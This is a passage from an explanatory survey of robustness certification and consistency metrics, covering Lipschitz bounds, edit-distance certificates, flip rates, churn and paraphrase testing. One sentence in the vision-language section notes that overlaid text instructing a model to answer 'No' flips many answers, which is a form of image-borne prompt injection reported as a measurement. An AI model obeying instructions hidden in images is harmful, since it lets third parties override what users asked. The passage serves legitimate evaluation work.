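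These images could differ from the originals by any amount. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that robustly trained classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes of this kind, even within the distances that robust training is supposed to cover. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this with 40 human raters. Their program took an MNIST digit, found a similar-looking digit of another class, and moved the first towards the second without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70 percent of raters agreed on a new label.

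With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, this happened for 37 percent of the automatic examples and 88 percent of the handmade ones. A network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87 percent at that limit agreed with the human labels on 63 percent of the automatic examples and 12 percent of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the right answer never changes within the limit, so for many images it guaranteed an answer that people considered wrong.

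With a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33 percent of the automatically generated examples that had changed the human label, while a network adversarially trained for that radius agreed on none. Only 21 of the 100 automatically generated examples had changed the label, so these percentages are imprecise. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks for a series of radii and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

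These results complicate the argument from class separation. The smallest distance between MNIST training images of different classes is 0.737, so by the proof in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, a classifier can keep the same label within about 0.37 of every image. Yet people changed their answer for about a fifth of the automatic examples at a distance of only 0.3. MNIST digits are centred and tidied, so the dataset lacks many of the ambiguous shapes between classes. The gap between its images therefore overstates how far a digit can change before it becomes a different one.

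Pixel distance does not match differences in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple pasted over the bird, a change of 19 in ℓ2. Random noise of the same size is hardly visible. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size misclassifies the pineapple image, while one whose output changes every time misclassifies the noisy image. They prove that constructing a distance without this problem is as hard as the classification task itself, because giving each input the label of its nearest labelled example under such a distance would always be correct.

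A low Lipschitz constant limits sensitivity in every direction, including those that change the right answer, so lowering it helps only up to a point that depends on the image. For colour photographs, the usual certified radius of about 0.14 in ℓ2 is far below 19, so excessive sensitivity is still the bigger problem there. The limit may be closer for larger ℓ∞ radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 per colour value can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, and some defences have aimed for robustness at 32/255.

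## Lipschitz bounds for transformers and text

The Lipschitz bounds described so far suit image networks, which multiply their inputs by fixed weight matrices. Language models are harder to bound because their main component, self-attention, has no global Lipschitz constant, and because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. Researchers have made some progress on both problems, but mostly with small models.

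### Why self-attention has no global constant

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector called an embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through layers of self-attention. A self-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, it then takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, uses softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The input therefore determines both the values and the weights used to average them.

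Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. A small example shows why. Take three tokens, 0, a and −a, each a single number instead of a vector, and set every weight matrix to 1. If the first token moves from 0 to t, its output is

(t·e^(t²) + a·e^(ta) − a·e^(−ta)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ta) + e^(−ta)).

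At t = 0, every dot product with the first token is 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. In the derivative with respect to t, the first token's own value contributes 1/3, and the change in the weights contributes the variance of the three tokens, 2a²/3. The total is (2a² + 1)/3, which is about 6.3 at a = 3 and about 600 at a = 30. Since a can be as large as we like, no fixed number bounds the derivative.

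The effect also occurs with finite changes. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output to 0.62 when a is 3, but to 28.4 when a is 30, because the token at 30 then receives 95 percent of the weight. Kim and colleagues likewise explain the general result by noting that the softmax shifts its weight onto one of the other tokens faster when those tokens are more spread out. They also show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not help.

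A real language model has a finite vocabulary, so its embeddings are bounded, and self-attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded region. But as Kim and colleagues point out, we cannot infer the constant's size from its existence. The inputs to each later layer also lie in a different region, which depends on the weights of the earlier layers.

### Bounds on a limited region

Luo and colleagues give several bounds on the local constant of a single attention layer. One, from a 2024 paper by Castin and colleagues, covers a ball of radius R around the origin:

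K ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n).

Here n is the number of tokens, W_V is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices, including the usual scaling of their dot products. When R is large, the bound grows roughly in proportion to R²√n, so doubling the radius roughly quadruples the bound, as does using 16 times as many tokens. An earlier bound grows with n(n + 1), which is about a million for a text of 1,000 tokens, while the corresponding factor in the newer bound is about 110.

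In the three-token example, a ball that just reaches the input (0, 3, −3) has a radius of 4.24, and the formula gives a bound of 112. For (0, 30, −30), the bound is about 11,200. The slopes at these two inputs were 6.3 and 600, so the bound grows about as fast as the slope but is many times larger.

A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues uses the attention weights. It grows with the square of the input's norm multiplied by a term for how sensitive the softmax is at that input. This term is close to zero if one token receives nearly all the weight, or if many tokens share it equally. The bound is about 13 at (0, 3, −3) and 1,200 at (0, 30, −30), roughly twice the actual slopes. These figures hold only at those exact inputs, while a certificate would require the largest value over a whole region, including places where the softmax is more sensitive. Yudin's group also turned the sensitivity term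 into a training penalty, called JaSMin, to keep it small.

### Changing the attention layer

Kim and colleagues proposed another approach, L2 attention, which computes the weights from the negative squared distance between a query and a key instead of their dot product. A distant token then gets almost no weight. In the three-token example, the slope becomes about 1.0 at both a = 3 and a = 30, and it never exceeds about 1.65.

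L2 attention has a global Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens n if the queries and keys use the same weight matrix. The bound does not depend on the magnitude of the input values. It grows as √n · log n in the Euclidean norm and as log n in the ℓ∞ norm.

Kim and colleagues tested L2 attention on predicting the next character of English text. With eight layers and a fixed learning rate, the test loss was 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.024 for L2 attention, where lower is better. Dividing each L2 layer by its Lipschitz bound raised the loss to 1.079. Changing the attention formula therefore raised the loss only slightly, and most of the increase came from forcing the Lipschitz constant below 1. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond ten layers at this learning rate, whereas L2 attention trained with up to 18 and reached its lowest loss, 1.008, with 12. These experiments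 concern training and invertibility and do not certify any predictions.

Normalization limits the size of the vectors instead. LipsFormer, a transformer design from 2023, scales the queries, keys and values to a fixed length before comparing them. Luo and colleagues say its attention layer is still not globally Lipschitz, because the bound grows with n², where n is the number of tokens. But the bound is finite for any fixed n, while the slope of ordinary attention is unlimited even with three tokens.

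Normalization can also greatly magnify changes to a vector that is close to zero, because it divides the vector by its own size. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Luo and colleagues conclude that it is not Lipschitz, while Kim and colleagues say that it is. The disagreement probably comes from a small constant that most programs add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A typical value of 0.00001 limits the magnification to a factor of about 316, and without the constant there is no limit.

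### Transformers trained under a fixed bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers whose Lipschitz bound held throughout training. They measured the size of each token's vector by its root mean square (RMS), its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries. The distance between two sequences is the largest RMS, over all token positions, of the difference between their vectors.

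They removed layer normalization and divided the dot products in attention by the vector dimension d instead of the usual √d. With this scaling, attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its inputs have an RMS of at most 1. They also divided the GELU activation by its maximum slope, about 1.13. In a network with N layers, each residual connection added (N − 1)/N of the input to 1/N of the block's output, so a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could not increase the network's constant. After every training step, they reduced the norm of any weight matrix that exceeded a chosen limit.

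The main experiment used a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of web text.

| Model | Largest permitted matrix norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 |
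| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the transformer was about half as accurate as the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. At that bound, a margin of 10 would certify the prediction only against input changes of up to about 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to matter in practice. The bound grows this large because, like the product bound, it multiplies across layers, and the matrix norms can exceed 1.

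The true Lipschitz constant of the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. This is only indirect evidence, since a network with small activations can still change its output abruptly.

The method worked better on a small task. A three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60 percent accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned.

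Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 may not protect a prediction against one changed token. Moving an embedding by an RMS distance of 0.01 could change the output scores by an RMS of 0.1. If the model has 50,000 possible next tokens and the whole change falls on one of them, that token's score changes by 0.1 · √50,000, or about 22. Replacing a token moves its embedding much further, by up to 2 in this model. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to attacks only on image classifiers and report no certified accuracy for text.

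### Measuring the distance between texts

The bounds above treat the input as a list of vectors that can move by any amount. Users and attackers can only change the text, which replaces one vocabulary entry's embedding with another's. Most points between these embeddings do not correspond to any text, so a certified ball around an embedding can contain infinitely many vectors but no other word's embedding.

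There are three common ways to measure the distance between texts. Embedding distance compares the vectors. Another method counts substituted words, which requires both texts to have the same number of words. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Here is how the two counts compare for changes to "the film was good":

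| New text | Substituted words | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film was goood | 1 | 1 | same |
| the film was bad | 1 | 3 | opposite |
| the film was great | 1 | 4 | similar |
| the film was not good | undefined | 4 | opposite |
| I enjoyed the movie | undefined | more than 10 | similar |

Neither count measures similarity in meaning. By both counts, "bad" is at least as close to "good" as "great" is, and the paraphrase in the last row has the largest edit distance. Embedding distance does somewhat better because words with related meanings often have similar embeddings. But opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close too. Embedding distance also differs between models, and inserting one word shifts the position of every later token.

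Edit distance is most useful for typing errors and for attacks disguised as typing errors. Luo and colleagues note that it satisfies the mathematical requirements for a distance, including symmetry and the triangle inequality, so the definition of a Lipschitz constant applies to it directly. Any model that accepts texts up to a fixed length, including a transformer, has a finite constant, because there are only finitely many such texts. Even a predicted label, coded as 0 or 1, has a constant of at most 1, because different texts are at least one edit apart. This constant guarantees nothing, however, since it allows a single edit to change the label. The difficulty is computing a constant for the scores that is small compared with the margins.

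### Certificates under edit distance

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, computed a Lipschitz constant for small convolutional text classifiers. Their method, LipsLev, guarantees that no combination of a stated number of character edits will change the predicted label.

The classifiers convert each character to a vector of 150 numbers. One convolutional layer with 100 filters then processes stretches of five or ten characters. The network adds the results over all positions and multiplies the total by a final matrix to get the class scores. With stretches of ten characters, the convolution has 150,000 weights.

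Edit distance applies only to characters, so LipsLev needs another distance for the vectors inside the network. It uses the ERP distance, which counts the cost of replacing one vector with another as the distance between them, and the cost of inserting or deleting a vector as its length. The Lipschitz bound has three factors:

- the most that one character edit can change the sequence of embeddings, which is either the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater
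- the sum of the norms of the convolution's weight matrices, one for each position in the stretch, because one character affects every stretch that contains it
- the size of the difference between the final weights for the two classes.

The product of these factors is an upper bound on how much one edit can change the gap between two class scores. Dividing the gap by this bound and rounding down gives the certified number of edits. If the gap is 2.7 and the bound is 1, two edits cannot change the label. During training, the program divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps the bound at or below 1.

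For one edit, the researchers could also check robustness exactly by running the classifier on every altered version of a text, up to 85,686 per input. The results below are percentages for the norm that certified the most texts at two edits.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
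| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 69.6 | 61.0 | 28.7 | 6.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

On AG-News, the certificate fails to certify more than a third of the texts that are robust to one edit. It takes about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check, and it can handle two edits, for which there are too many edited versions to check exhaustively. The Fake-News results are the best, but they come from only 50 texts, while each of the other datasets has 1,000.

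The constraint also reduces accuracy. On SST-2, the same architecture without it reached 86 to 89 percent on a validation set, but none of its predictions could be certified. With the constraint, accuracy fell to between 63 and 67 percent. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried penalizing a large Lipschitz constant during training instead of enforcing a limit. With the strongest penalty, one version of the network became nearly constant, so its certificates were valid but almost useless. It had 56.2 percent clean accuracy and 55.7 percent certified accuracy, compared with 7 to 11 percent certified under the enforced limit, but always giving the same answer would also score 55.7 percent.

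Longer texts were easier to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also contribute. It adds up evidence over all positions, so a long text can build up a larger margin while the maximum effect of each edit stays the same.

Extending LipsLev to modern language models would require a bound for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A single typo can change how it splits a word and replace one token with several. Transformers that read individual characters avoid this step, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that these models do poorly on some character-level tasks. Bounds for attention also use distances between vectors, and it is not clear how to convert those distances into edit distance.

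### The largest models with useful bounds

The largest language model with a small enforced Lipschitz bound appears to be the 145-million-parameter transformer by Newhouse and colleagues. It has a bound of 10 and an accuracy of 21.2 percent. Developers now train models with a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many. If a useful certificate must also show that predictions on real text stay the same after a stated change, the best example is the much smaller single-layer LipsLev classifier.

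Larger examples may exist, since this is an active area. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites work on certifiably robust transformers with 1-Lipschitz attention and on a certifiably robust transformer for images. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

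Other methods can certify some text models without a Lipschitz constant for the network. Interval methods track the range of values each neuron can take, and researchers have used related techniques to certify transformers against synonym substitutions. These methods need a short list of permitted replacements, because allowing any character at any position would cover every text of the same length. Randomized smoothing can handle insertions and deletions, but it has the same drawbacks as it does for images.

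None of these certificates covers free rewording. A guarantee against two character edits does not apply to a paraphrase such as "I enjoyed the movie", and one against synonym substitutions does not apply to a sentence with a different structure. To find out whether a large language model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of a question, an evaluator currently has to ask it each version and compare the answers.

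## Consistency metrics for image classifiers

Testers also compare an image classifier's outputs across versions of the same image, especially for changes that certificates do not cover, such as small rotations or shifts. The metrics differ in which outputs they compare and whether they use only the predicted label, so two metrics can give 20 percent and 80 percent on the same six predictions.

### Which images to compare

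Let f(x) be the predicted label for image x, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For N perturbed images x′ᵢ with originals xᵢ, the flip rate against the unperturbed input is

(1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)].

If the perturbed images form a sequence of n frames, like a short film of a picture sliding sideways, a tester can instead compare each frame with the one before it. The flip rate between consecutive frames is

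(1/(n − 1)) · Σ 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)], with j running from 2 to n.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, compares two randomly shifted copies of the same image, with neither serving as the reference. If s and t are the random shifts, his classification consistency is the probability that

f(x shifted by s) = f(x shifted by t).

Suppose a classifier labels six frames A A B B B B. The label changes once between neighbouring frames, so the consecutive flip rate is 1 in 5. Four of the five later frames have a different label from the first, so the flip rate against the first frame is 4 in 5. The table adds three other sequences, and its last column shows how many of the 15 possible pairs of frames have different labels.

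| Labels | Consecutive frames | Against the first frame | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B B B | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| A B B B B B | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 15 |
| A A A B A A | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 15 |
| A B A B A B | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 9 of 15 |

The consecutive rate detects flickering but counts a lasting change only once. It also depends on step size. If the tester halves the steps in the first sequence, the single change accounts for one comparison in ten instead of one in five, and the rate falls from 20 to 10 percent. Comparison with the first frame detects lasting changes, but it gives a lower rate to the flickering sequence in the last row than to the first sequence, which changes only once. It also depends heavily on the prediction for the first frame, as the second row shows. Comparing pairs avoids this dependence but cannot show whether the original image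 is the one classified differently from the others.

Zhang's consistency is the probability that a classifier gives two randomly shifted copies of an image the same label, which can differ from one minus the flip rate against the unshifted image. If a classifier labels the unshifted image "cat" and labels 90 percent of its shifted copies "cat" and the rest "dog", the flip rate is 10 percent. Two random copies agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they disagree 18 percent of the time. Some later papers, including *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), use "consistency" for agreement between an image and one shifted copy, so figures with the same name may not be comparable.

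### ImageNet-P and its baseline

ImageNet-P, the perturbation benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, uses both kinds of flip rate. It turns each ImageNet validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, for ten kinds of perturbation. In eight of them, including rotation, brightness and motion blur, each frame slightly alters the previous one. The translation sequence, for example, slides the image one pixel at a time. For these eight, the benchmark compares consecutive frames to measure how often one small step changes the label. Comparing each translated frame with the first would mix shifts of one pixel with shifts of 30 pixels.

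The other two perturbations are random noise. Each frame adds fresh noise to the clean image, so the order of the frames is arbitrary and the benchmark compares every frame with the clean one. Comparing neighbouring frames would combine the effects of the noise in both. If noise changes label A to B in 10 percent of frames, two noisy frames disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability adjusts for the fact that some perturbations cause far more flips than others. The mean flip rate, or mFR, is the average of the ten ratios:

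mFR = (1/10) · Σ FP(model, p) / FP(AlexNet, p),

where FP is the flip probability and p is the kind of perturbation. Here are three of the ten for ResNet-50, using Zhang's measurements:

| Perturbation | AlexNet flips (%) | ResNet-50 flips (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.89 | 3.03 | 62 |
| Gaussian noise | 23.65 | 14.04 | 59 |
| Scale | 23.53 | 11.32 | 48 |

ResNet-50 has a better ratio for scale than for brightness, although it flips almost four times as often when the scale changes. Over all ten perturbations, its mFR is 58.0 percent, while its unnormalised average is 7.9 percent. Dividing by the baseline's flip rate stops noise and scale from dominating the average, which is useful for ranking networks. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) defines the ratio for any baseline model, not only AlexNet.

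### Changes that leave the label alone

A classifier's other predictions can change while its top label stays the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this with the top-5 distance, which compares the five highest-ranked labels before and after a perturbation. In simplified notation, it is

d = Σ |i − min(rᵢ, 6)|, with i running from 1 to 5,

where rᵢ is the old rank of the label that is now in place i. The cap at 6 means that a label entering the top five counts as coming from sixth place, however low it was before. Swapping the top two labels gives a distance of 2, reversing the top five gives 12, and replacing all five gives 15.

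The flip rate and the top-5 distance can move in opposite directions, because a network's top label can change less often while its top-five list changes more. Adding batch normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a network, to the 19-layer network VGG-19 lowered its mean flip rate (mFR) from 66.9 to 65.1 percent but raised its normalised top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5 percent. The distance does not depend on the network's confidence, so a swap between two labels with nearly equal probabilities counts as much as a swap between two with very different probabilities.

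A tester who has the predicted probabilities can compare them directly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two lists of probabilities P and Q is

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(c) · ln(P(c)/M(c)) over all classes c. It is 0 if the lists are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label flips but the divergence is only 0.0002. If they go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.55 and 0.45, the label stays the same but the divergence is 0.17. The divergence therefore detects a prediction that is close to flipping, but it barely registers a flip between two nearly tied labels.

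Like the Lipschitz constant, the divergence depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores by 10 before the softmax would lower the divergence from 0.17 to about 0.006 without changing any labels. It is therefore better suited to comparing perturbations of one network than to comparing different networks.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, use a simpler measure, the average absolute change in the probability of the original top class. They report it alongside the flip rate to check whether flips are just near-ties. For ResNet-50 on shrunken images with a black background, a one-pixel shift changed the label 20 percent of the time and changed this probability by an average of 0.086, including images whose label stayed the same. Near-ties alone would have produced a much smaller average.

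### Shift consistency, 2018 to 2024

Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, so researchers commonly assumed that shifting the image would not change the label. Azulay and Weiss tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images. When they cropped a random square from each photograph and moved the square by one pixel, three standard networks from the PyTorch library changed their top label 6 to 7 percent of the time. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, the same networks changed their top label 18 to 20 percent of the time, and a ResNet-50 from another library reached 29 percent. They applied a fixed shift to every image and did not search for one that would fool the network.

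They trace the problem to subsampling, in which a network lowers the resolution by keeping only some of the values. In Zhang's example, keeping the larger value from each pair in the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, with the end wrapping round to the beginning, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

Training on shifted images reduces flips, but mostly for images similar to the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss found that the chance of a flip was near zero for images typical of this framing but approached 30 percent for the least typical ones. A flip rate measured on a standard test set may therefore underestimate the rate for pictures from, say, a security camera.

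To fix this, Zhang blurred the values slightly before subsampling, a standard step in signal processing. This raised the consistency of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 89.2 to 91.3 percent, while doubling the number of layers raised it only to 89.8. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2 to 77.0 percent. In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on shrunken images and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 percent of the time. They explain that blurring protects only linear operations. After blurring and subsampling, two shifted copies of a signal can have the same total, such as 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, but subtracting 5 and applying ReLU turns the first into all zeros and leaves a 1 in the second.

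Results also depend on the kind of shift. Many tests use cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side reappear on the other, whereas a real camera movement brings new content into view. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that networks built to withstand cyclic shifts could still be fooled 11 percent of the time by realistic one-pixel shifts. In leading models of the time, such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40 percent of test images. That figure is not a flip rate, since a representation can change without changing the label.

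### Current vision models

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them with attention. These models are not automatically stable under shifts either. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, gave 91.4 percent of images the same label after a random cyclic shift by whole pixels and 89.8 percent with half-pixel shifts. A redesigned version did so for 99.5 and 99.4 percent, respectively, with almost the same accuracy. In *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), rotation changed 4.7 percent of the predictions of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, and 45.3 percent of those of its most heavily pruned version.

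Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words, so testers use questions with a short list of possible answers. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, altered each image in 27 ways, using small shifts, crops, rotations, changes of scale and distracting text. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. Both papers report the percentage of altered images for which the model's answer changes, and the percentage of original images for which at least one alteration changes the answer.

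| Model | Shifted versions that flip | Images that flip under at least one shift | Images that flip under any alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2 | 16.8 | 37.6 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues used eight shifts. If each shift independently flipped 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers, about 49 percent of images would have at least one flipped answer. Only 19 percent did, so the flips are concentrated in a minority of vulnerable images. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models, and their figures come from only 560 images, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

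GPT-4o's 93 percent comes almost entirely from text on the image, such as an instruction to answer "No", so it arguably measures whether the model obeys instructions hidden in pictures. Wani and colleagues separated the effect of the text's meaning from the effect of adding an overlay. An overlay naming an answer flipped 19.2 percent of predictions, random letters flipped 6.4 percent, and an empty box flipped 4.3 percent. Rotation has a similar problem, because it can change the right answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

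The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more robust. Wani and colleagues conclude that they are not, but in Rosenfeld's tests, the answer flipped at least once for 52 percent of images with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 36 percent with the 7-billion version. Wani and colleagues also found that a model's internal representation can change a lot while its answer stays the same, and flip rates do not detect this.

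Flip rates also vary greatly with the questions. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that changes such as blur and exposure flipped 15 to 19 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on a robotics dataset, 43 to 44 percent on a multi-step reasoning dataset, and 44 to 58 percent on medical images. These rates come from question pools assembled to test a method for correcting flips, so they may not represent the full datasets.

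### Consistency and accuracy under corruption

Accuracy under corruption, which uses the true label, can stay almost the same while many predictions flip. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images before and after a blur:

| | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 14 |

Accuracy can understate how much blur affects a classifier's predictions. The flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes, is never smaller than the change in accuracy and can be much larger. In a set of 100 images, accuracy falls from 80 to 78 percent after blurring, but 14 images change label by going from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct. Another 14 images are wrong both times. If 5 of these also move from one wrong label to another, 19 images change label in total, and the flip rate is 19 percent.

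When Wani and colleagues shifted images, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct, so most of the changes cancelled out in overall accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) counts the two directions separately for vision-language models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. At low severity, 1.79 percent of answers went from correct to wrong and 1.05 percent from wrong to correct. At high severity, the figures were 6.33 and 1.78 percent. A plausible reason for the wider gap is that mild corruption mostly changes uncertain answers, in both directions, while severe corruption destroys information that the model needs. The same paper uses "flip rate" for the share of correct answers that become wrong, which leaves out the other changes.

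Accuracy and consistency can rank networks differently. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than VGG-19 on both clean and corrupted images, but in ImageNet-P's translation sequences VGG-19 changes its prediction slightly less often, at 41 percent of AlexNet's rate compared with 44 percent for ResNet-50. Still, a consistent answer to an individual question is some evidence that the answer is correct. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right when their answer stayed the same under every alteration, including rewording of the question.

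### Churn

Churn is the share of inputs on which two models disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it for models A and B on a sample S as

C(A, B) = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[A(xᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)].

The formula for churn looks almost the same as the one for the flip rate, and people often call both "consistency" when they report the share of predictions that agree. The flip rate compares one model's predictions before and after the input is changed. Churn compares the predictions of two models on the same input, usually an old and a new version of the same product. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), "churn" is the industrial name for what researchers also call model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. Companies try to reduce it because changed predictions can disrupt software built around the old model, even when accuracy does not improve.

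Accuracy puts only loose limits on churn. If the old model is 90 percent accurate and the new one 91 percent, churn can be anywhere from 1 to 19 percent. It is 1 percent if the new model keeps every correct answer, fixes mistakes on 1 percent of the inputs and repeats the rest. It is 19 percent if the two models never make a mistake on the same input, and it cannot be higher because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves this upper limit and proposes softer versions of churn that avoid the abrupt jump when a predicted label changes.

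Churn does not measure stability under perturbation. Two identical copies of a fragile classifier have zero churn. A model that always answers "cat" has 100 percent churn relative to one that always answers "dog", although perturbing an image never changes either model's answer. A single test can also mix the two effects. If a company updates an online model and a tester compares the new version's answers on blurred images with the old version's answers on the originals, the result combines the effects of the blur and the update. Running the new version on the originals as well separates them.

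## Consistency metrics for language models

For a language model, the perturbation set is usually a set of paraphrases. This takes more preparation than shifting an image by a pixel, because the tester has to make sure every wording has the same meaning and decide when two free-text answers count as the same.

### Making a paraphrase set

*Same Question, Different Answers* uses a fairly typical procedure. GPT-4.1 mini rewrites each question several times, following a different hint each time, such as to reorder the clauses or adopt a casual tone. A filter then removes near copies. It divides the number of words shared by the original and the paraphrase by the length of the shorter one, and keeps the paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8. For example, "Who wrote the novel Emma?" and "Who wrote the book Emma?" share four of five words, so the filter would discard the second version.

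Two further checks concern meaning. GPT-4.1 mini gives a yes-or-no answer on whether both versions ask for the same information. A natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, must then give a probability of at least 0.75 in each direction. Testing only one direction could miss a lost detail, since "the patient has chest pain" follows from "the patient has severe chest pain" but omits the severity.

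Comparing sentence embeddings is simpler but less reliable. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can have similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings. They generated 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical questions and checked each with three inference models. A rewording passed if at least two models gave a probability of at least 0.85 that it and the original followed from each other. Two language models then rejected 23 of the 1,776 that passed. A clinician reviewed all 1,776 and restored eight of the 23, leaving 1,761.

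In *Same Question, Different Answers*, five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs of questions to test the automatic checks. They agreed with the checks on 98.0 percent of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 92.4 percent of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Even with 92.4 percent agreement, many GSM8K questions could have a faulty paraphrase, because each question had an average of 8.4 paraphrases. If the other 7.6 percent of paraphrases all changed the meaning, and these faults occurred independently, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. The real share is likely lower, because the faults probably cluster in questions that are hard to reword. But a metric that requires a correct answer to every wording would still count errors caused by faulty paraphrases against the model.

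### Turning answers into labels

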